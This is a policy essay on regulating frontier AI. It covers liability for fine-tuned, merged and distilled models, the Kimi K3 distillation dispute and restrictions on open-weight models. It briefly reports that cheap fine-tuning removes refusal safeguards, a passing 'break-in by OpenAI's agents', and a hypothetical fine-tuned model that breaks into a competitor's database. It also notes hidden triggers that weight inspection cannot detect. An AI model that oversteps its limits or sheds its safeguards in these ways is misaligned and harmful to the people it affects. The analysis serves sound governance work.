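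The fullest published reply is more sympathetic. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call entity-based governance a "foundational layer" that other rules should supplement. For example, a company's own procedures could require a new review whenever staff gave a model much more time to reason, even if its weights had not changed. But Goemans and colleagues say this approach works poorly for open-weight models and scattered development, may turn into box-ticking, and may favour established companies if it involves licences. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which such rules would cover, so their warning about favouring established companies runs against their employer's commercial interest.

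### How far the law has followed

Recent American laws use company size mainly to spare smaller firms. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 says that legislators added a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". They later raised it to $500 million in response to opponents. Revenue indicates which companies can afford to comply, but *More on SB 53* argues that a model isn't safer just because a lean start-up trained it. The legislature partly conceded this in the bill's findings, which say that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. CSIS reports that an earlier draft would have required the attorney general to propose a response if that happened, but legislators dropped the clause.

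The FRONTIER Act came closer to the Carnegie proposal. Its June 2026 discussion draft defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill lowered the revenue threshold and added a threshold of $1 billion in AI spending over three years, about a third of the annual spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. For the largest developers, outside verifiers would also have assessed "governance policies and practices", which is a company-wide duty.

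*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text published by Lori Trahan's office, defines AI spending more broadly than the Carnegie wording does, in that it covers artificial intelligence of any kind. The carmaker's self-driving software would therefore count. The definition also includes money spent on security and evaluation, with the odd effect that a developer just below the threshold could move into a stricter tier by testing its models more thoroughly.

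The July bill kept the state laws' compute threshold alongside its spending test, so the developer with forty smaller models would have no duties under the bill or the state laws.

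## Who answers for a fine-tuned, merged or distilled model?

Under most current tests, a firm that alters someone else's frontier model becomes legally responsible for the result only if the change uses an enormous amount of computing. If it uses less, either the original developer remains responsible or nobody has any duty specific to frontier AI. Under most of these tests, a model that a firm trains on a frontier model's answers counts as unrelated to the frontier model.

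Altered copies are a problem for object-based rules, which must define what counts as the object. Suppose officials list Fable 5 by name, and someone with a copy of the weights retrains them for a day. If the list still covers the altered file, it may also cover later descendants that have little in common with the original. If it doesn't, a day's training is enough to escape the rule. An activity-based rule can regulate the retraining, though legislators must still decide how much retraining should trigger it.

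They must also decide who answers for the result. The original developer knows how it built the model and can often fix a fault once, so that companies downstream don't each have to. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, use this argument to justify duties on original developers, but they also point out that the original developer often doesn't know who is altering its model. The firm doing the fine-tuning knows what data it used, although it may lack the staff or equipment to test what it has made.

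### Four legal tests

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model is generally responsible for the result only if the changes are very large. It becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes use more than one third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission calls this threshold indicative, so a smaller change could still be enough. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a fixed threshold instead, which for a model with systemic risk is one third of 10^25 operations.

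The EU AI Act leaves some doubt about whether these modifiers have any duties, which only the EU's Court of Justice can settle. The act's article on changed products covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and does not mention general-purpose models. Recital 109, in the preamble, limits a provider's duties after fine-tuning to the change itself, for example by adding the new data sources to the existing documentation. Hacker and Holweg note that the recital could apply only to original providers, but they think it more likely covers anyone who fine-tunes. Otherwise, an organisation could fine-tune a systemic-risk model on hate speech and nobody would owe the act's safety duties for the result.

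California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have divided responsibility between a model's original developer and anyone who fine-tuned it. Under the June 2024 text in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model and become its developer. Legislators later added a requirement that the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million.

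Smaller changes produced what the bill called a "covered model derivative", a category that included exact copies, copies with their safeguards removed, and copies given new tools or data. The original developer had to provide reasonable assurance that neither its model nor the derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its duty to be able to shut models down covered only the derivatives it controlled. The original developer therefore remained responsible until someone else spent enough on changing the model, at which point responsibility moved to that person.

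SB 53, the California law now in force, has no category for derivatives. Compute from the original training run counts toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, along with compute from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't avoid the law by stopping the original run at 9 × 10^25 operations and doing the rest of the training later. But the law defines a frontier developer by the compute the developer itself has used or intends to use, which matters a great deal for a firm that starts from somebody else's model.

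New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, was the only one of the four with a clause on distillation. It counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. But its duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. The final amendments replaced the act's trigger with California's, which has no distillation clause.

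### One model and three firms

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Firm A fine-tunes it with 10^24 operations, and Firm B continues its training with 7 × 10^25. Firm C trains a new model on the original's answers with 8 × 10^24 operations and does not use the original's weights.

Some of the tests also depend on cost. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and achieves 4 × 10^14 operations a second, Firm A's work costs about $1.4 million, Firm B's $97 million and Firm C's $11 million.

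| Test | Firm A (fine-tuning) | Firm B (continued training) | Firm C (distillation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guideline | Not a provider | Provider of the modified model | Provider of a new model, without the systemic-risk presumption |
| SB 1047, as vetoed | No duties as a developer; the original developer answers for the derivative | Developer of a new covered model | No duties |
| SB 53 | No duties | Probably no duties | No duties |
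| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | No duties | Unclear | No duties, although its model counts as a frontier model |

Firm B only just meets the European threshold, because one third of 2 × 10^26 is about 6.7 × 10^25. If the original model had taken 2.2 × 10^26 operations, the same work would have fallen below the threshold. Firm B may not know the true figure, since developers often keep it secret. For modifiers who don't know it, the threshold is fixed at about 3.3 × 10^24, one twentieth of the threshold here. A firm that used 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the same model would therefore be a provider if the original developer kept its compute secret, but not if the developer published the figure.

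A relative threshold also rises as models grow. Someone could add 3 × 10^26 operations, three times California's threshold for a whole frontier model, to a model trained with 10^27 and still fall short of the one-third threshold. SB 1047's fixed threshold avoided that problem, but it would have covered a growing amount of routine work as computing became cheaper. The bill's June text would have let a new state agency change the threshold starting in 2027.

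SB 53 is hardest to apply to Firm B. The finished model took 2.7 × 10^26 operations to train, so it is clearly a frontier model, but Firm B carried out only 7 × 10^25 of them. The natural reading of the law excludes Firm B because only a developer's own computing counts. The rule on adding up compute arguably lets the state count the original run against Firm B. But then the original run would count against Firm A too, and a student who fine-tuned the model for an afternoon would become a frontier developer. A court would probably want to avoid that result.

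The original RAISE Act was unclear about Firm B for the same reason, and its spending test made the answer depend on the hourly price of chips. At $2 an hour, Firm B spends just under the $100 million threshold, while at $2.10 it spends $102 million.

Firm C is above the European minimum for a general-purpose model, so it has the ordinary duties, but it is below the 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk. Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU does, barely changes the total. If the original model uses 10^12 operations to produce each token, ten billion tokens of answers would add 10^22 operations, or about a tenth of one per cent. Firm C would have to collect two trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

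Hacker and Holweg would deal with this by presuming that a model distilled from one above the threshold has inherited its capabilities, unless evidence shows otherwise. The Commission could also use its existing power to designate Firm C's model individually. Either way, officials would need to know that the model exists and where its training data came from.

The RAISE Act's distillation clause would mainly have covered large developers that distilled small versions of frontier models. Firm C's model would have qualified as a frontier model because it cost more than $5 million, but Firm C would have been too small to owe any duties. Dropping the clause therefore made little difference to start-ups that distill larger rivals' models.

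Merging shows the weakness of compute tests even more clearly. A developer can combine two fine-tuned versions of the same model by averaging their weights, which takes no training and almost no compute. The merged model may have abilities from both versions, yet merging uses close to zero compute under the one-third test and adds almost nothing to the total counted under SB 53. Under SB 1047, the merged model would probably have been a derivative, so the original developer would have had to answer for a combination it had never seen.

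A series of modest changes can have a similar effect. If three firms in turn each add 5 × 10^25 operations to the original model, none of them passes the European test, although together they have added three quarters of its training compute. Hacker and Holweg explain that the Commission's consultation paper contained a partial remedy, under which whoever first pushed the combined compute past 10^25 operations would become the provider. That would stop developers from dividing a project to stay below the systemic-risk threshold, but it wouldn't help with a model that started above the threshold.

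### Cheap changes that matter

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to the effect of the change. Hacker and Holweg cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which a small amount of fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour significantly and in ways the trainer did not expect. Fine-tuning can also stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it originally.

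Other important changes involve no training. Companies often connect a model to a collection of documents that it searches before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Hacker and Holweg contrast a system that searches an ordinary company archive with one that searches the files of a nuclear oversight agency. The two systems have the same weights and training compute, but the second is much more dangerous.

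Changes that use a lot of compute, on the other hand, may be harmless. A firm could use Firm B's entire compute budget to teach a model more languages. Still, one reason to presume that large changes matter is that the later stages of training can add much to a model's capabilities. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that these stages may have used 40 per cent of the compute for OpenAI's o1. On that estimate, an outside firm that started from o1's pre-trained weights and repeated the later stages would have used two thirds as much compute as the pre-training did, well above the European line.

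A regulator could treat every fine-tuned model as substantially changed until its maker proved otherwise. This would catch dangerous changes that take little computing power, but every small company that adapted a model would need a testing programme. Hacker and Holweg propose a compromise that keeps the one-third threshold and adds "consequence scanning", a short, structured review of what might go wrong. If the review found a major risk, the modifier would become a provider however little computing power it had used. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually pass the review, unlike fine-tuning on hate speech.

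The review would catch obvious risks in the data or the intended use. It would be much worse at catching emergent misalignment, which by definition surprises the person who causes it. Hacker and Holweg use that phenomenon to show that compute thresholds are inadequate, but a review based on foresight has a similar weakness. To detect the misalignment, someone has to run the changed model and compare it with the old one.

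That comparison requires testing a copy of the original model under the same conditions. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a base version for this purpose. A customer that fine-tunes a model through an API has no copy of its own, so it would depend on the developer to keep the original available.

The comparison also needs enough trials. Suppose the original gives a usable answer to a certain dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts, and the fine-tuned version does so five times in 10,000. The risk is five times as high, yet a tester who made 1,000 attempts on each would more likely than not see no failures from either, while a company with millions of users would see many.

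Finally, legislators would have to decide which risks count and how to handle a change that improves some and worsens others. Hacker and Holweg would treat a change as insubstantial if it improved several kinds of behaviour and worsened only one, as long as the improvements mattered most for the model's intended purpose. This rule is sensible for a customer service chatbot but would be a mistake for frontier risks, because it could treat a change as insubstantial when it made a medical model more accurate for doctors but also more useful to someone making a pathogen. Elsewhere they say that any major increase in risk should make a change substantial, which is a safer rule for such cases.

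### Kimi K3 and the problem of distillation

Distillation is the hardest case because no weights pass between the models. An investigator can sometimes recognise a fine-tuned copy by comparing its weights with the original's. A distilled model may differ from the original in design and number of parameters, so the only connection may be that its developer trained it on the original's answers.

Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in July 2026, just after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Kratsios also alleged that the company had built an internal platform for distilling American models.

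Moonshot had denied the rumour the day before. Its head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, said K3's performance came from original improvements to its architecture, not from copying existing models (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). He also described an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, that he said could get the benefit of 40 trillion tokens from 20 trillion.

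After the accusation, Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, joked that the company deserved a Guinness World Record for researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Xia's dates leave out three days in June when Fable 5 was also available, but even with those days, nobody could have built a model of K3's size from nothing in that time. The argument is weaker against a more modest accusation, that Moonshot had nearly finished K3 and then used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, which can be quick.

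In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), outside researchers said the government had not produced evidence for its claim. Dean Ball, co-author of the entity-based proposal and by then at OpenAI, criticised K3's release but accepted that distillation could not explain the model's performance. His concession deserves some weight because he worked for one of Moonshot's competitors.

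The best public evidence about Moonshot concerns earlier models. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that data about the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If these claims are true, they make the July accusation more plausible, but they aren't evidence that K3 learned from Fable 5.

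"Distilled" is also difficult to use as a legal category, because a law would have to specify how much of another model's output makes a new model its derivative. If each of those 3.4 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, Moonshot collected 17 billion tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of a 20-trillion-token training set. That share might have little effect if the developer mixed it in with the rest of the data, or a large effect if the developer used the best examples to teach reasoning at the end of training.

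The original RAISE Act would also have been hard to apply to K3 because it defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Anthropic has not published the size of Fable 5, so outsiders can't tell whether K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, is smaller.

Even if the law had a clear definition, regulators would need records that developers rarely publish. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, a document describing the model, but few developers disclosed in any standard way whether they had trained on another model's outputs. If the US government restricted K3 as a derivative of Fable 5, an American company running K3 would have no practical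 way to check the claim, and it would be even less able to recognise the next such model before officials named it.

A rule on collecting answers is easier to apply. Anthropic based its February complaint on breaches of its terms of service and regional limits, which concern how the companies obtained access. It can use its logs to show that someone opened hundreds of false accounts, whatever happened to the answers afterwards. A legislature could make that conduct an offence, or require developers to report it, without deciding whether the student model was a copy.

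Such a rule would be hard to enforce against a company in Beijing, and it would not cover answers that users had already posted publicly. After the accusation against Moonshot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. Sanctions would apply to the company, so the government would not have to decide what K3 is, but it would still need credible evidence of what Moonshot did.

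### A defective product or careless conduct?

Courts already have two ways to assign responsibility after a model causes harm, and these resemble object-based and activity-based rules. In a product liability case, the court decides whether the product was defective, and a careful maker can still be liable. In a negligence case, it decides whether the defendant was careless. If Firm A sells clinics a fine-tuned model that recommends a fatal dose, the patient's family could win a product liability case by proving the model was defective. To win a negligence case, they would have to show that Firm A skipped a precaution a reasonable company would have taken.

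The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI models. Member states must write it into national law by December 2026. Under Article 8(2), someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market also counts as a manufacturer.

The directive takes its definition of a substantial change from product safety law where such law exists. Under the EU's general safety rules, a change to a consumer product is substantial if the original risk assessment did not foresee it, it makes the hazard different or worse, and someone other than the end user made it. The amount of compute used does not matter. Firm A's fine-tuning could meet that test if it introduced the dosing error.

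Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's concept of substantial modification should apply to AI instead, so that a new provider under the act would automatically be a new manufacturer under the directive. This would make the two laws consistent, but it makes the choice of test more important. If a court also adopted the one-third threshold, Firm A would escape liability as a manufacturer for an error it had created. Hacker and Holweg avoid this result only because they add their review of consequences to the compute threshold.

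The directive also protects a new manufacturer if the defect is in a part of the product that it did not alter. A garage that replaced a car's brakes, for example, could defend itself by showing that the steering failed. But fine-tuning can change every weight in a model slightly, so there may be no separate part to examine. Hacker and Holweg suggest comparing how often each version produces the harmful output. They would hold the modifier responsible if the original model does not produce it at a statistically significant rate. Otherwise the original developer would be responsible, and both may be liable if the modifier made an existing problem worse. This comparison again requires a baseline and enough trials.

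The product liability directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and the loss of their data. A person falsely accused of a crime in a fine-tuned model's output, or denied car insurance by the model because of their ethnicity, would have to rely on national tort law or anti-discrimination law.

Under these laws, responsibility usually depends on what each party could reasonably have done. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable when its search box completed people's names with defamatory terms. Nobody at Google had written the suggestions, but the company had to act once it knew about a problem. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to hold developers and fine-tuners of AI models to a similar standard. Firm A could then owe a duty of care even if its change were far too small to make it a provider or a manufacturer.

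American proposals disagree about how much responsibility should shift away from the original developer. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would treat a company that deploys an AI system as its developer if the company substantially modifies or intentionally misuses it, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks, would keep much more responsibility with the original developer.

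Under the model bill, the original developer stops being the manufacturer only if it proves that someone else's change was not reasonably foreseeable and was the proximate cause of the harm, meaning that the change was closely enough connected to the harm for the law to treat it as the cause. Routine fine-tuning never counts as such a change, nor does any change the developer should have known its release would enable. In the case of Firm A's dosing model, the original developer would therefore probably remain the manufacturer. Clinics and Firm A could still share the liability, because the bill covers everyone whose acts were a proximate cause of the harm.

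The bill handles merged models better than the compute tests do. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, including the developer of any base model "from which the model was derived", each counts as a manufacturer. But the bill does not define "derived". A claimant harmed by K3 might argue that it derived from Fable 5. If the argument succeeded, Anthropic would be liable for a model that, according to the government, Moonshot built by taking from Anthropic. The proximate cause requirement would probably defeat the claim, but an express exception for unauthorised distillation would be safer.

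The bill also blurs the line between product liability and negligence, because a court would consider the developer's conduct when deciding whether a model was defective. It would look at the developer's testing, security and monitoring, including whether the developer had tested how easily fine-tuning could remove the safeguards. Under a second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), victims of catastrophic harm could recover from a frontier developer without proving either negligence or a defect.

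The SAFE AI Act draft comes closer to this second approach, since developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models even if they had not been careless. For a fine-tuned model, both "unintended" and "their models" are open to argument. If Firm A fine-tunes another developer's model to pursue sales aggressively and it breaks into a competitor's database, the original developer did not intend the break-in, but it could argue that the model was Firm A's by then. If the clause covers versions modified by others, a developer that publishes its weights could be liable for changes made by strangers. But if it covers only the version the developer released, the developer could escape liability for a flaw in its own training once a customer made the slightest change.

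The sponsors can still settle this in the legislative text. When they released their outline in November, Representative Don Beyer said they were seeking comments on that text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. They could adopt the European comparison, so that the original developer remained liable for behaviour that also appeared in the unmodified model and the modifier was liable for the rest. Victims would still have reason to pursue the original developer whenever they could, because Firm A, which spent $1.4 million on its changes, might be unable to pay for even one serious accident.

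## What can rules do once weights are published?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the law can punish the developer but cannot make it take the model back. Any rule meant to limit the copies has to bind the people and companies that hold or run them. In July 2026, US officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models in this way. They held back, and in November the Commerce Department tightened Chinese companies' access to American chips, which affects models not yet trained.

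### Publishing, holding and using

Suppose a company posts a model's weights on Monday and several thousand people download them. On Wednesday, outside testers find that the model reliably helps users work with a dangerous pathogen. A regulator can order the company to remove its own copy, warn the public, hand over its test results and pay a fine. The company can also publish a safer version, but anyone who wanted the dangerous ability will keep the original file, which still works. If the company had sold the model as a service instead of publishing its weights, it could have blocked those requests for every customer on Wednesday.

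A rule on publishing weights has to apply mainly before release, by requiring tests, approval or a gradual rollout. Fining a developer afterwards may deter the next one, provided the next one has money or a reputation within the regulator's reach.

Rules can also apply to holding or running a copy, and these work better for very large models. Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, far too much for a laptop. Most people who want to use it must rent it from a company with a data centre, and officials can find that company. This advantage fades as smaller models catch up. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

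The third target is what people later do with the model. Laws against hacking and fraud apply whichever model the offender used, and a published model's licence can add its own limits. Licences are weak protection because the developer has to discover the breach and sue. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited it.

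| Target | Who must comply | What a rule can still do after release | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | The developer | Fine the developer, award damages, set terms for its next release | Copies already downloaded |
| Holding or running a copy | Cloud companies, businesses, public bodies | Stop open commercial use, require security checks | Private machines and foreign hosts |
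| Later uses | Whoever uses the model | Punish hacking, fraud or unlawful decisions | People who are willing to break the law |

### How existing rules treat openness

The EU AI Act gives open-source developers a partial exemption. Under Article 53, providers do not have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies building on their models if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on how to use it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, providers do not qualify for the exemption if they charge for the model or if their licence forbids commercial use.

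The exemption is based on the assumption that people who can examine a model need fewer documents about it. That is reasonable for the model's architecture but much less so for its training data, which most developers of open-weight models do not publish. The Act is therefore right to still require a summary of that data.

An open model with systemic risk loses the exemption, so its provider owes the same duties as the provider of a closed model. Some of these duties are much harder to perform when the weights are public. Özcan and colleagues explain that providers can't monitor misuse on other people's machines, so the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages providers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users. The Commission can ask for a recall, but that would achieve little because the provider can withdraw only its own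 copy.

Few open models have lost the exemption because of their training compute alone. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, three prominent Chinese open models from the winter of 2025–26, each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train. That is roughly half the European threshold, so each would have lost the exemption only if the Commission had designated it individually.

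California's SB 53 makes no exception for open-weight models. Publishing weights counts as deploying the model, so a frontier developer must issue the same transparency report as it would for a paid service. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, exempted published weights altogether.

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency within the US Commerce Department, reported on powerful AI models with widely available weights. It looked for "marginal risk", meaning the danger that publishing weights adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act if a model crossed one, possibly by restricting access to weights. In January 2025, President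 Trump revoked the executive order that had required the report, but government testers have since produced much of the evidence the agency wanted.

### How far behind are open models?

The gap between open and closed models determines how long society has to prepare for a new capability before people can use it without the developer's safeguards. The most detailed public measurements concern hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares two Chinese open models with earlier closed ones.

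AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst and others for a security specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February 2026. A longer test involved a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

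The open models were also cheaper. One long attempt on the network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its methods to them. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected bank.

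Kimi K3 narrowed the gap further but did not close it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3's ability to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

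The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to compare the models' abilities. An ordinary customer would face those safeguards, but K3's own safeguards did not stop the testers from developing exploits. For a criminal, the practical difference between K3 and a closed model would therefore be smaller than the difference in their scores.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general capability index in the first part of 2026. In October it estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. One possible reason is that some developers' training data includes the public questions. Even by the longest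 estimate, a hospital would have less than a year to prepare. AISI cautions that the recent pattern may not hold for the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

### Do safeguards survive further training?

Once the weights are public, the main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. AISI says people with access to the weights can often reverse that training easily.

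*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which less than a dollar's worth of further training seriously weakened a model's safeguards. The experiments also worked on closed models, through the fine-tuning services that developers sell. Gomes rightly concludes that restricting open weights does not fix the underlying weakness. However, the developer of a closed model can inspect what customers want to train on, test the result and close an account, while nobody can do any of this for a downloaded copy.

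Users can weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes had this effect, and standard tests often failed to show the change. A hospital that adapts an open model for its own records could weaken the safeguards without noticing.

Developers differ in how much protection they build into their models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American comparison models, although it seemed harder to manipulate with clever prompts than other Chinese open models. In the same evaluation, CAISI warned that users who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards in any case.

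A law that required only refusal training before publication would therefore protect honest users more than it hindered determined attackers. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, because an attacker has less to recover. Whatever the method, a test before publication should measure what the model can do after a competent person has tried to remove its safeguards.

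### What open weights add to defence

Open weights helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it required real attack commands and the models couldn't distinguish the victim from an attacker. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. The company said the work took hours instead of days and none of its sensitive data left its systems.

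Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but its account is specific and the problem it describes is real. Closed developers could partly solve it by verifying defenders in advance and giving them access with fewer filters, as Anthropic did for selected partners with Mythos 5. But this helps only organisations already on the list, and a company under attack can't wait a week for approval.

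The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* sets out the disagreement over whether attackers or defenders gain more from open-weight AI. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

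An experiment that Epoch AI published in October supports Papadatos. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before users receive the update. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn those fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had already repaired the flaws, but an attacker only needed to act before the update reached users. Mozilla could shorten that delay, but most makers of hospital equipment would find it much harder to do the same.

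The question remains open for biology, where attack and defence are much less alike. A person can patch software in a day, while developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes many months even in an emergency. Özcan and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety.

### Can restriction reduce safety?

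Gomes argues that banning a useful model can leave regulators knowing less about what people are doing, if people have no supervised alternative. Demand for the model remains, so users turn to informal copies, foreign cloud services or providers outside the reach of Western regulators. Countries with few advanced chips lose the most, because adapting somebody else's published model is often their only way to have a model under their own control. According to figures Gomes cites, only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those countries have centres that offer suitable chips.

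The evidence for displacement is weaker than the argument for it. Gomes points to a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted chips, and to a survey in which 69 per cent of cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. Both cases show that people evade restrictions, but not that the evasion did more harm than unrestricted access would have done. A ban that stopped most would-be bioterrorists could still be worth having even if it inconvenienced many office workers.

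A better argument for open weights is that outsiders can study and modify an open model in ways that a closed service doesn't allow. AISI uses open weights in some of its own safety work. If regulators cut off access, the people best able to find a fault might be employees of the company that made the model. Also, if only the United States restricted publication, American developers would stop publishing and users would download Chinese models instead.

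Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course in which developers open a model in stages as they show that each stage is safe. A developer might begin with a monitored service, then share the weights with selected researchers, and publish them only if tests find no serious danger. This approach makes sense because access is easy to widen but almost impossible to narrow. However, every delay hurts a small developer that depends on publication to attract users.

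### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers in mid-July and promised to publish the weights by the 27th. American companies were already adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, and K3 was nearly as good as the best American ones. British and American testers published their joint assessment on 23 July. They could measure the model while Moonshot still held the only copies, but they had no power to make a company in Beijing delay the release.

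The idea of restricting such models was about a year old. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off unlicensed American access. The White House had considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation had blocked both plans, but some of them had since left, and K3 revived the idea. The accusation that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 was another reason for restrictions.

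The two plans would have regulated different things. The Entity List attaches to a company and mainly restricts what others may send it, so it is better suited to controlling a chip supplier than a programmer who downloads a file. The hosting order would have regulated an activity inside the United States, where officials can inspect data centres and collect fines. The order would have been hard to satisfy, because nobody can inspect the model's 2.8 trillion weights and confirm that Moonshot didn't train in a hidden response to a secret signal. That uncertainty is the best reason to keep a foreign model out of a power station's control room, but it is a poor reason to stop a student from using it.

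Industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. The signatories conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that if most businesses depended on two or three closed services, one breach or hidden fault could affect them all at once, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice it beforehand. They also argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on demonstrated harm.

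Requiring demonstrated harm before regulators intervene is sensible for products that a maker can recall. A developer cannot recall published weights, so regulators who wait for demonstrated harm will miss the one effective moment to intervene, which is before publication.

Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei explained why in a statement for the company on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression. He argued that this danger would be the same whether or not the government published its weights, and that a model trained secretly for an army might be the worst case. His second fear was misuse by criminals or terrorists, which he argued a ban on American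 businesses wouldn't prevent because it wouldn't apply to most terrorists.

Amodei proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would show whether an open model was more dangerous, so nobody would have to assume the answer. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

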